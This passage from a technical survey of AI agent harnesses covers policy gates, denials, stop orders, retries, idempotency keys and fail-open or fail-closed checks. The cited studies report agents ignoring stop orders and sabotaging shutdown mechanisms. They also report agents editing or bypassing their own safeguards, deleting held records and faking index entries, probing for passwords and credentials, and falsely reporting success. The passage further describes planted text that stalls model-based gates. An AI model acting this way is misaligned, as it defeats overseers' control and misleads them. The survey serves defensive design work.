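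Yu and colleagues also built a model-based verifier that reads the whole conversation before each change to the database. Agents completed 47.2% of the airline runs with the verifier, compared with 47.6% with the compiled gate. The verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 runs and made the runs 74% longer on average, while the compiled gate decided within microseconds. Agents solved 38% of tasks in all five attempts with the verifier and 32% with the gate, but the difference was not significant. With a local model as the verifier, that share fell to 16%.

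In some successful runs of these airline tests, the agent left the database unchanged rather than finding another way to do what the customer wanted. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, 117 of the 250 gated runs succeeded, but the gated runs made only 28 database changes in total, so at least 89 runs succeeded without changing anything. In those cases the correct response was to leave the booking alone. Halting at the denial would have left the database in the same correct state, but the customer would have received no explanation.

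The retail results are better evidence that agents keep working after a denial. Agents with a gate made 1.28 changes per run, almost as many as the 1.34 made by agents without one, and they broke far fewer rules.

### A precise reason

*LEANGUARD* compares bare denials with denials that explain what is missing. Across five models, the explanation reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, tried each denied action an average of 1.9 times without an explanation and 1.4 times with one. Agents also met the missing requirement more often, for example by looking up the customer or obtaining a confirmation, and then got the call approved. This happened for 5.5% of denied actions without an explanation and 9.1% with one.

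When a call is denied, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives the reviewer's reasoning and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, according to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The harness interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within a rolling window of 50. OpenAI found that, in internal use, Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

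These recovery rates measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against one another.

| Source | What counts as recovery | After a denial | Without a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LEANGUARD*, bare denial | The gate later allows the denied action | 5.5% of denied actions | Not applicable |
| *LEANGUARD*, explained denial | The gate later allows the denied action | 9.1% of denied actions | Not applicable |
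| Sah and colleagues | The agent completes the task | 18.7% of episodes | 21.3% |
| Davidovich and colleagues, known solution works | The agent solves the task | 59.1% of trials | 80.5% |
| Davidovich and colleagues, new solution needed | The agent solves the task | 46.7% of trials | 66.2% |
| OpenAI, Codex | The agent finds an acceptable solution | More than half of cases | Not reported |

Agents in *LEANGUARD* completed most of their tasks despite the low rates, so they often managed without the denied action or had never needed it.

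An explanation can also reveal too much. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tests gates on an agent that negotiates prices for a seller. In one set-up, a rejected offer goes back to the agent for one revision, with feedback that deliberately omits the buyer's price limit. An explanation such as "this offer exceeds the buyer's limit of 80 dollars" would give the seller the information that the gate should protect. Similarly, if the refund agent were hijacked and learned the exact approval threshold, it could split a payment to stay below it.

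More text isn't always better either. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares interventions with and without a visible warning on question-answering tasks. The warning helped GLM-4.7 but appeared to distract Qwen-3-8B. A longer explanation tailored to the situation made MiniMax-M2.1 substantially worse. The warnings concerned likely failure rather than policy denials, but the results suggest that an operator should test the wording with the model that will receive it.

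### A permitted alternative

A reason for a denial is useful only if the agent can act on it. In tests of NOMOS, 61% of denials in the airline tasks and 84% in the retail tasks enforced the rule that a customer must confirm a change first. After such a denial, the obvious next step is for the agent to ask the customer and then try again.

A faulty rule can leave an agent with no way to continue. In NOMOS, the language model turned the retail policy's instruction to authenticate customers at the start into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The compiler's checks repaired this rule. In a test without those checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. An agent blocked by such a rule would appear to have failed to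 recover, even if the denial came with a good explanation.

A system can also supply the alternative itself. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which checks a tool call while the model is still writing it and steers the model to a compliant call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. This works if the rules are precise enough for a program to determine which calls comply, as they were in the retail and airline tasks tested.

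### A model that acts on the refusal

Stronger models tend to make better use of a denial. On the airline tasks where Reddy and colleagues' gates intervened, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 66.7% of gated runs and gpt-4o-mini in 33.1%. The comparison is rough, because the gates intervened on different tasks for each model and GPT-5.2 also outperformed gpt-4o-mini without gates.

However, general capability doesn't ensure that a model heeds a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gives agents questions that their search tool cannot answer. An ordinary search tool returns irrelevant passages for these, and the agents often copied an answer from them. When the tool refused and explained why, three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 83.7% of the questions, up from 24.4%.

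The more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 increased their rate of declining only from 1.4% to 3.2%. Search-R1, a model trained with rewards for exact answers and none for "unknown", declined in under 1% of cases.

For Sonnet and Opus, an instruction in the prompt worked better than the tool's refusal and raised the rate to 17.3%, but for the other three models the refusal was far more effective. An operator who relies on deny-and-continue should therefore explain what a denial means, both in the agent's instructions and in the denial itself, and retest both after switching models.

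## Do agents stop by themselves when they should?

Under deny-and-continue, the agent has to decide when a task has become hopeless. An operator could also rely on the model to stop whenever a user tells it to or the evidence calls for it. Experiments from 2026 suggest that most models don't reliably stop in either case, though some do much better than others.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. The agent started deleting them and kept going after Yue told it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

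### Orders to stop a run in progress

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested such orders under controlled conditions. The agent's task was to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and write a summary. After its first or second command, the agent received an order to stop issuing commands and report what it had done. The order came either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

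None of the 40 agents stopped when ordered to. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. The 20 agents that received the order in a command's output never mentioned it, while the 20 that received it as a message all mentioned it, but only after finishing the work. In 20 control runs without an order, every agent completed the task.

The two models in this test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024, and the result does not hold for all models. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the order in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In a further test of six models with simulated tools, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, but the other five each stopped in at most five of 20. The five included Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, so age alone doesn't explain the failures.

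Ignoring an order in a tool's output can be the right response, because attackers plant instructions there. A message in the conversation is a fairer test of obedience, but only the two GPT-4o models were tested that way. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether current models obey a genuine order from their user.

The measure is also strict, since even one more command counts as a failure, however harmless. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lets an agent observe, save a checkpoint and report after a stop signal, but not continue the workflow. The GPT-4o agents would probably fail this test too, because they finished the whole check.

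Munirathinam also cites a 2025 study of more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues. In it, several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

A model that obeys a ban before it starts a task may still ignore an order to stop partway through. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs when the server's login notice prohibited automated access, but it never stopped mid-task. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped mid-task but withdrew at login in only 11 of 20 runs. Operators therefore have to test the two situations separately.

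In the six-model test, Munirathinam also tried a harness that searched every tool result for the halt order and ended the run when it found one. It stopped all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when the models decided, and none of the 60 control runs. This confirms that the code works, since a model cannot continue once the harness stops calling it. But anyone who can write to a tool result could also stop the run. A separate control channel for the operator would avoid that risk.

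### Tasks that no permitted action can complete

Often nobody gives an order, and the agent has to conclude on its own that it should stop. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a written rule:

- **Retention:** bring a store of records under its size limit. Deleting everything the rules allow still leaves it too large, and the remaining records are under a legal hold.
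- **Release:** deploy new software that needs an approval token, which the release manager hasn't issued.
- **Sharing:** send a partner a customer list that includes people whose data a privacy policy doesn't allow the company to share.

In each case, the agent could stop, report the conflict and leave the protected data or system alone.

The researchers then prompted the agents to persist. The task included a line telling the agent to see the work through, and whenever it tried to stop before meeting the goal, it received a message to keep going, up to six times. Across four models, these prompts raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. In some conditions, a scripted user also replied each time the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop.

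| Condition | Violations, three open-weights models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added prompts | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, prompts to persist | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Prompts and a silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Prompts and a user who says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Prompts and a user who expresses trust | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Prompts and a user who asks for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% |

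Lee and colleagues conclude that a questioning user restores safety to roughly its level without the prompts. However, the questions may explain only a small part of the improvement. In the open-weights models, the violation rate was 68.8% with no user and 47.2% with a "silent user", which was a message stating that there was no response. The questioning user's rate was only 5.5 points lower than the silent user's, a difference of eight runs in 144 that could be due to chance. All runs with a user also paused once for approval before the first change to a file or database, although this pause didn't block violations. The evidence is stronger that expressing trust in these models is risky, since violations were then almost as frequent as with no user.

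Many violations involved tampering with the safeguard itself, and a gate gives little protection if the agent can edit its settings. In the Release task, agents changed a setting that only the release manager was allowed to change, and one rewrote the check inside the deployment script. In the Retention task, some agents raised the size limit. One deleted records under the legal hold and then restored their index entries with invented values.

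These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, because no run could reach its goal without a violation. The study also covers only three tasks and one commercial model. GPT-5.6 Luna never broke the rule in the Release task, and 11 of its 13 violations in the condition with the prompts and no user came from the Retention task. The agents' standard instructions told them to keep working, so they were under some pressure to finish even in the first row of the table.

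Operators still have a reason to use such prompts. On ten hard optimisation problems, the prompts raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%, because the agents checked their work more. Solution quality levelled off by the fourth reminder, so an operator could limit the number of reminders with little loss of quality.

### Agents that find the problem and carry on

One explanation for such failures is that agents don't realise they are stuck. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested this with 102 software repair tasks. They took tasks that agents could normally attempt and broke the environment, for example by making the source code read-only. For each run, they identified the step at which the agent's own tool results were enough to show that it couldn't continue without outside help.

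With barriers of this kind, eight models reached that point after an average of 7.5 steps, then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. The harness ended 34.0% of runs, usually at the 80-step limit. The agents could have ended the run at any time by submitting their work as unverified.

Some agents used the extra steps to guess administrator passwords, try to read protected credentials or disable tests. These unsafe requests appeared in 3.9% of runs overall and 18.0% of runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, always after the agent had enough evidence to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made only 10 or 11 more calls on average and never reached the harness's limit, but 4.1% of Sol's runs included an unsafe request.

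Agents also continue after a check of their own has failed. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control, where one analysis often depends on the result of an earlier one. For example, the agent has to check that the measuring instrument is precise enough before analysing variation in a product. The benchmark tests agents on the same decision with data that passes the check and with data that fails it.

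Across 13 models, agents made the right choice in 92% of cases when the data passed the check and 19% when it failed. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly recorded that the check had failed, then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

The 19% makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Quality-control experts reviewed a sample of the reports and estimated that in 47% of the cases where the data had failed, agents relied on analyses that they should have excluded. By the experts' standard, agents were right in 50% of those cases and in 75% of the cases where the data passed, a much smaller gap than when every forbidden calculation counts as an error.

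*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of reasons not to act. Its benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is straightforward. The other has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two sources that contradict each other, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right.

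On average, 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act and 59.1% of those in which they shouldn't. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed both the act task and the abstain task in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 followed at 59.4% and was the only model to do better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

How often models abstained correctly depended strongly on the reason for stopping. Among pairs in which the model had passed the straightforward task, it also abstained correctly in about 76% of cases with a failed tool, but in only about 32% with conflicting evidence. A tool failure is a clear sign that something is wrong, while contradictory records may each look normal. But when the reason to stop emerged during the run, 74% of the failures came after it had appeared in a tool result, so agents often had the evidence and still did not stop.

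Agents were also no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In another case, three models tried to transfer five million dollars, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

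Some failures in this benchmark caused no harm. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it withheld the action but never told the user there was a problem. For the refund agent, that would keep the money in the account but leave the customer and the shop waiting.

### Giving agents permission and a way to stop

Agents may continue because they treat an unfinished task as a failure. Chen and colleagues therefore gave them a tool for asking a person for help and told them to use it when they could not solve a problem with the environment themselves. Using the tool ended the run and sent a ticket describing the problem.

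| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of the evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that reached the harness's limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.9% | 0.7% |

The tool is easy to add, but it helps only models that use it. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in 19.7% of the runs where it needed help. The tool also led a few agents to give up too early. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help without writing any code. The fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

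Permission to stop had a larger side effect in *DMAIC-Bench*, which told agents that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that continuing after a failed check would earn no credit. GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops and changes of course rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. The benchmark has 52 decisions where the agent should stop or change course and 248 where it should continue, so the model gained about 29 correct decisions of the first kind and lost about 37 of the second. The change is an improvement only if a wrong continuation does more harm than a needless stop.

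The other 12 models still made fewer than 50% of decisions correctly when the data had failed, so a belief that stopping counts as failure can't be the whole explanation. In a follow-up test on 32 tasks, Peng and colleagues stated the rules for each check without mentioning completion. DeepSeek-v4-pro then made 44% of the decisions with failed data correctly, up from 19% when it only had permission to stop, and it continued correctly about as often as before. But the same wording cut GPT-6 Astra's correct continuations by 42 percentage points. An operator should therefore test these instructions on both tasks that should continue and tasks that should stop.

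An instruction can also partly make up for missing supervision. Lee and colleagues asked agents to keep a file recording what they were doing and the evidence for each decision. In runs with prompts to persist and no user, this lowered the violation rate across three models from 51.4% to 35.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell to 2.1%, the same as with a user who asked questions. But gpt-oss-20b's rate stayed at 54.2%, even though it kept the file in all 48 runs.

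### Requiring evidence before a run can end

Agents can also stop too soon and report success without having finished. Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes evidence-carrying termination, in which the harness accepts a claim of completion only if recorded evidence supports it. It works in four steps:

1. Before the run, the operator fixes a list of required answers, the permitted calculations and the people, places or dates that the evidence must cover. The agent can't change this list.
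2. During the run, the harness records a receipt for each tool call, including its source, its result and whether it succeeded.
3. To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each required answer, it gives the value, the receipts that support it and the calculation that produced it.
4. A fixed program checks the receipts and repeats the calculation. If every check passes, the run ends as complete. Otherwise, the agent receives the reasons and continues.

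Suppose an agent has to report the shop's total refunds for June. If it adds up only three of the four weekly figures, or uses a figure from May, the program rejects the answer. A language model that judged the answer by its wording could easily miss the error.

Jason Liu compared this method on 22 synthetic tasks with an existing controller that accepts common signs of completion and with a language model that reviewed the full record of the run. Each method handled 66 runs that started unfinished and 66 that started with all the necessary evidence.

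| Method | Unfinished runs ended too early | Finished runs wrongly told to continue | Runs completed with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model as reviewer | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The extra checks added about 0.9 decision turns and a quarter of a US cent per run compared with the controller. The zero is less surprising than it looks, because the program was designed to detect most of the errors in the test. The tasks were also simple data queries with exact answers. A task such as writing a polite reply to a customer has no list of required values for a program to check.

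The certificate also proves only that the answer follows from the recorded results. If the operator leaves out a requirement or the harness records a false receipt, the program can accept a wrong answer. A receipt from the payment service would be evidence that a refund was paid, but the shop would still depend on the service to report it correctly.

If the checking program crashes, it returns "continue". This is fail-closed in that the claim of success is not accepted, but the run keeps going. The method also cannot approve ending an impossible task. Jason Liu leaves the controller to decide whether a run is stuck. Without a way to end impossible tasks, repeated rejections would push the agent to keep trying, much like the prompts that doubled violations in the impossible tasks. An operator who requires evidence of success should therefore also let the agent report, with evidence, that it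 cannot succeed.

### Which stops to enforce and which to leave to the model

A harness should enforce any stop that doesn't require judgement, such as a user's order to stop, a limit on steps or spending, or a ban on a particular action. A program can apply these regardless of what the model does, but the program and its settings must be out of the agent's reach. This capacity is often missing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had classified, and found no stop in about 80% of them. In incidents with agents where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the technical means to carry it out.

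Other stops require an understanding of the task, such as judging whether two records contradict each other or whether useful work remains after a test fails. Fixed rules can't cover every case, so the model has to recognise many of them. Its judgement is most useful for deciding when to ask for help and explaining why. It is too unreliable to be the only protection against an irreversible action, especially since agents abstain no more often when an action would change something. For the refund agent, the model could decide whether a ticket is unclear enough to need a person, but a gate should still check the recipient and amount of every payment.

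The harness can also help a model act on what it has found. Chen and colleagues added a monitor that detected patterns of evidence, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. It then reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a partly completed request for help. With the monitor, Qwen3-Coder-30B requested help in 42.5% of the runs that needed outside help, up from 16.3%. After a request, the harness removed the barrier and let the agent continue, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The success rate on tasks without a barrier barely changed.

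A person who takes over a stopped task also needs to know what the agent has already done. In the main experiment, almost all tickets fully described the barrier and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe the agent's progress. The harness could supply much of the missing information by attaching a list of the changes it had executed. If the refund agent stopped after paying the customer, the accounts team would then know that the 450 dollars had been sent but not recorded in the ledger.

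## Which errors should be retried, and what if the check itself fails?

Unlike an enforced denial, a tool error can leave it unclear whether the call took effect. The harness has to account for this before it retries, because a repeated search only takes a few extra seconds, but the refund can be paid twice, at a cost of 450 dollars.

### Transient errors, permanent errors and unknown outcomes

A transient error, such as a brief overload, will probably clear on its own. A permanent error will recur every time the harness repeats the same call. When the outcome is unknown, the call may or may not have taken effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a test environment called LIMBO that injects all three classes of error into six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The table below adapts LIMBO's list of faults.

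| Error | Class | Did the call take effect? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Service unavailable, retry later" | Transient | No | Retry after a delay |
| Rate limit with a stated waiting time | Transient | No | Wait that long, then retry |
| Outage that persists | Permanent for this run | No | Stop retrying and report it |
| Rejected arguments, such as a renamed field | Permanent for this call | No | Correct the arguments |
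| Time-out or internal server error on a write | Unknown | Perhaps | Find out, or retry in a way that cannot duplicate the effect |
| Time-out on a batch of writes | Unknown | Perhaps in part | Find out which writes are missing and repeat only those |

A time-out on a read-only call can be treated as a transient error and retried, since a second read does no harm. The error code alone may not show which kind of error occurred. Joshi found that a model provider can return the same code for an overload, a short rate limit and an exhausted usage allowance. The right wait is a few seconds for an overload, about a minute for a short rate limit, and until the stated reset time for an exhausted allowance. In one case, a harness could misclassify "weekly limit, try again in two days" as a short rate limit and keep retrying.

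Halting on every tool error would stop many runs that a retry could save. Suppose each attempt at a call in the six-step refund has an independent 15% chance of a transient error. Without retries, at least one call would fail and halt the run in 1 − 0.85⁶ = 62% of cases. With up to three attempts per call, only 2% of runs would halt. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* lists a tool with no fallback as an anti-pattern because its failure forces the agent to return an error or halt the whole workflow.

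Agents often recover from such errors without help from the harness. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, made 15% to 20% of tool calls fail in simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. Agents that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults. Agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52, but this difference could be due to chance. A harness that halted on errors would have prevented all 73 recoveries. Gupta also reports that rate limits did the most damage, but the difference between rate limits and a mixture of faults was 2.5 percentage points, or two episodes out of 80, which is too small to rank them.

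*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) injected faults such as slow connections and server errors into three sets of website tasks, and web agents' success rates dropped significantly. The researchers had expected an agent to reload the page after such an error, as a person would. Both studies mainly used models from 2024 or early 2025, so current agents may recover more often. Even so, if the harness retries failed reads automatically, the retry doesn't depend on the model.

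### A refund that times out

Suppose step 4 of the refund run times out. The payment service may never have received the request, it may have paid but its reply was lost, or it may still be processing the request. The harness receives the same time-out in all three cases. The next table shows how much the customer ends up with for each way the harness could respond.

| Response | Request never arrived | Paid, reply lost | Still processing |
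|---|---|---|---|
| Retry blindly | $450 | $900 | $900 |
| Halt | $0 | $450, not in the ledger | $450, not in the ledger |
| Check the payment list, retry if the refund is missing | $450 | $450 | $900 |
| Retry with the same idempotency key | $450 | $450 | $450 |

An idempotency key is a unique label on a request, like the identifiers in Zhu and Wang's system. The service never executes two requests with the same key, so the harness can repeat a request until it receives an answer. In Li's billing service, which follows the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with different details produces an error, so nobody can accidentally use it for another payment.

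(Some actions need no key. Li's billing service treats a refund of a given charge as naturally idempotent, so a second request for it has no further effect. The danger in the example arises if the shop pays refunds as new transfers.)

Checking the payment list fails when the original request is still in progress, and Li proved that no amount of checking can fix this without further information. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within a time T if the original request never arrived. It must then send a second request before T. Now suppose the original request is slow and executes after a delay δ. If the payment list lags by λ and δ is greater than T + λ, the agent has the same information when it decides as it would if the original request had never arrived, so it still sends the second request and the customer is paid twice.

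Waiting solves the problem if the service guarantees a maximum processing time Δ. The agent can wait for Δ plus the lag λ, check the list, and retry only if the refund is missing. If Δ is one minute and λ is two minutes, the agent waits three minutes. But few services publish such a maximum. In Li's tests with widely varying delays, even an hour of waiting per run was less effective than keys.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models. The most capable models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated only 0.5% of writes whose reply had been lost, while weaker models duplicated 18%. But when the original request was still in progress, the most capable models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of episodes. The agent had received an ordinary success message, so there was no error to handle.

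When every write accepted an idempotency key, agents used one in 98% of episodes, and the share of all episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. These rates come from tests with injected faults, so duplicates should be much rarer in ordinary use. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had omitted the key on its first attempt or changed it on a retry. The harness should therefore create the key itself. When a harness component attached keys automatically, 99% of episodes ended with every action done exactly once.

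The harness must also store the key before sending the request so that it can reuse the key after a crash. This fits Joshi's rule that a harness should log every side effect before executing it. If the tool accepts no key and offers no way to check the outcome, as with one of Li's simulated social networks, the harness can only ask a person or report the outcome as unknown. The agent's own report is unreliable here, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes where they had duplicated an action.

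### Delays, retry budgets and circuit breakers

Once a retry is safe, the harness needs rules for when to retry and when to give up. The usual method is exponential back-off, which lengthens the wait after each failure, plus a random variation called jitter. Joshi's harness waits between half a second and 32 seconds after failed requests to a model. If the wait doubles each time across that range, the seven waits add up to about a minute. Without jitter, a hundred agents that failed together would all retry at the same moment and could overload the service again.

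A retry budget limits the total number of attempts or the total time. It has to cover all layers of the system, because their retries multiply. Suppose the model calls the refund tool up to three times, the harness makes three attempts for each of those calls, and the payment library sends three requests for each attempt:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests

A system without idempotency keys could pay the customer 12,150 dollars if every payment goes through but every reply is lost. Each layer's limit of three looks cautious on its own, but the limits multiply across layers. The extra requests also arrive when the service is least able to handle them.

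Joshi found a version of this problem in the harness behind *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, where the request layer can make three attempts in each of six rounds, for up to 18 in total. Joshi concludes that the whole episode, from the first failure to an answer, needs a stated limit on time and attempts, and that no layer should retry a failure another layer has already retried. Joshi's harness follows the first rule but still breaks the second. Joshi recommends putting the retry decision in one function that takes the error type, attempts so far and elapsed time, and returns a single action.

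Joshi wrote these rules for requests to the model's provider, but they matter even more for tools that change something. A retry hidden in a lower layer also keeps the agent from learning that the outcome was in doubt. In Li's tests, automatic retries of this kind cut the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once from 72% to 50%. The lower layers should retry only reads, and writes that carry a key, and should pass every other time-out up as "outcome unknown".

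If a service is down for an hour, even well-spaced retries are a waste. A circuit breaker counts each tool's failures and blocks calls to it for a while once there are too many. AWS, for example, suggests blocking a tool when half its calls fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out, then sending a test call after 30 seconds to see whether it has recovered. If each time-out takes ten seconds, the agent loses 50 seconds before the breaker trips, after which calls fail immediately. All runs that use the tool should share the breaker, or each will lose those 50 seconds.

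AWS also recommends a fallback chain, from a second tool to a reduced service and finally to a person. For the refund, this might mean trying the usual payment service, then a second one, then the accounts team. But switching services after a time-out is as risky as a blind retry, because the first service's key won't prevent a duplicate refund at the second. The harness should use the fallback for a payment only if it has confirmed that the first attempt didn't go through. It also shouldn't use the chain after a denial, because that would automate a workaround.

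### When the gate gives no answer

A gate can time out or crash. A check has no effect outside the harness, so the harness can safely repeat it, and a short retry is the sensible first response whether the gate fails open or closed. Park and colleagues report that PolicyGuard, the prompt filter that blocks after ten seconds without an answer, made 95% of its decisions within 2.4 seconds. Three attempts of 2.4 seconds each would fit within the ten-second limit. If slow answers were independent, all three attempts would fail for about one in 8,000 prompts, but in a real outage they are not, so the operator still needs a rule for when every attempt fails.

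Park and colleagues chose to block because they consider a false alarm only an inconvenience compared with a leak, but blocking can cause more false alarms than the classifier's error rate suggests. On 927 test prompts, PolicyGuard wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. But the classifier returned correctly formatted output for only 834 prompts, and the system used a second method to extract the decision for the other 93. A gate that blocked all badly formatted output would have blocked those 93 prompts, about one in ten, regardless of their content. An operator who chooses a fail-closed gate should therefore measure how often the classifier's output is unusable as well as how often its decisions are wrong.

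Reddy and colleagues instead let a call proceed when its gate crashes, so that a bug in the gate doesn't block good calls. Their airline tools originally had no gates, so a crash only returns the risk to its earlier level. This argument is weaker if an operator has given the agent more freedom because of the gate.

Whether to fail open or closed depends on which has the lower expected cost. Suppose 1 in 1,000 refund calls is fraudulent and each fraudulent one loses the shop 450 dollars. Letting a refund through while the gate is down then has an expected cost of 45 cents. If holding it back costs the shop a dollar in extra customer support, failing open is cheaper.

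This calculation assumes that the outage is unrelated to the call. If an attacker can crash the gate or make it time out, the unchecked calls will include the ones the attacker wants to get through. If that raised the share of fraudulent calls to 1 in 10, letting a refund through would cost 45 dollars on average. Failing open is therefore reasonable for calls with small or reversible effects, such as edits in a version-controlled folder, and for gates that an outsider cannot cause to fail. Payments, deletions and messages containing private data need a gate that fails closed.

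A closed gate doesn't have to end the run. An outage is usually transient, so the harness can save the run, wait for the gate to recover, and check the call again. The harness should tell the agent that no decision was available, because an agent that mistakes the outage for a policy denial may look for a workaround. A failure to write the audit record raises a similar choice between stopping and carrying on.

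### Machines that cannot safely do nothing

An agent can delay a refund until the gate recovers, but a robot can't wait that long to release a person its arm is pressing on. In *AuthGuard-R*, the operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and approves a few further actions in advance under a separate emergency policy. In an emergency, the robot may then stop, release dangerous force, call for help or return to a marked safe position without a new mission approval. Each action still has conditions based on the robot's trusted state. Otherwise, an attacker could bypass the gate by claiming an emergency, for example to send a delivery robot home.

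An early test of *AuthGuard-R* had a similar gap. The researchers intended to let the robot return to base only if a trusted reading showed a low battery, but they left that condition out of the mission policy, so the gate accepted a return it should have refused. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

The paper also warns against the opposite mistake, letting the robot's controller carry out the model's raw commands when the gate crashes. The model's commands should reach the motors only through the gate, and the emergency controller should be a separate trusted part. The experiments test the gate against unauthorised actions but not crashes, so they don't show how well the emergency actions work during an outage.

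The same approach could help software agents that hold a resource or leave work half finished. The refund agent's emergency list might include releasing the lock on a customer's record, cancelling a queued payment and alerting the accounts team. Reversing a payment that has already gone out doesn't belong on the list, because it moves money again and needs its own check.

### Halts that an attacker provokes

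An attacker can exploit a fail-closed check to stop work, either by triggering a false alarm or by preventing the check from returning a result. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated an early version of the false-alarm attack against chat systems, using safety filters' false positives to block legitimate users' requests. With agents, the attacker may not need access to the user's system, because agents read web pages, files and messages that other people write.

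Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that planted text can make a model-based gate reason for so long that it becomes unusable. They tested a web agent on ten shopping tasks, with a gate that checked every action.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average check time per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 s | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 s | 5 |
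| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 s | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 s | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could be due to chance. The time-outs are stronger evidence. The closed gate blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions, while the open gate let the agent submit a purchase in a run where 10 of 11 steps had gone unchecked. The attacker gains something under either setting, but denied purchases are easier to correct than unauthorised ones. The slowdown also varied by model, from about 28 times for the gate in this test to about three and seven times for two other models.

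The damage can spread if several agents share a gate. In one multi-agent test by Zhou and colleagues, a single affected agent kept the others waiting for about two minutes and cut the system's throughput by 23%. If the harness halts on the first time-out, one planted document could end the runs of agents that never read it.

Zhou and colleagues tried three defences, and none solved the problem. A filter for planted instructions missed the malicious text because it read like ordinary safety analysis. A more capable model could take even longer, because it followed the planted structure more faithfully. Limiting the gate's output reduced resource use, but the pipeline still had to either allow or block the action when the gate reached the limit. The limit is still worth having, because a check that fails at a set point is better than one that keeps an agent waiting twelve minutes for a decision.

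Other designs reduce the exposure at some cost:

- **Separate capacity for each customer or run** keeps one slow check from delaying everyone else, but some computing power sits idle.
- **Fixed rules as a backup** can decide simple calls when the model-based gate times out. Reads can continue while payments wait, but somebody has to write and maintain the rules.
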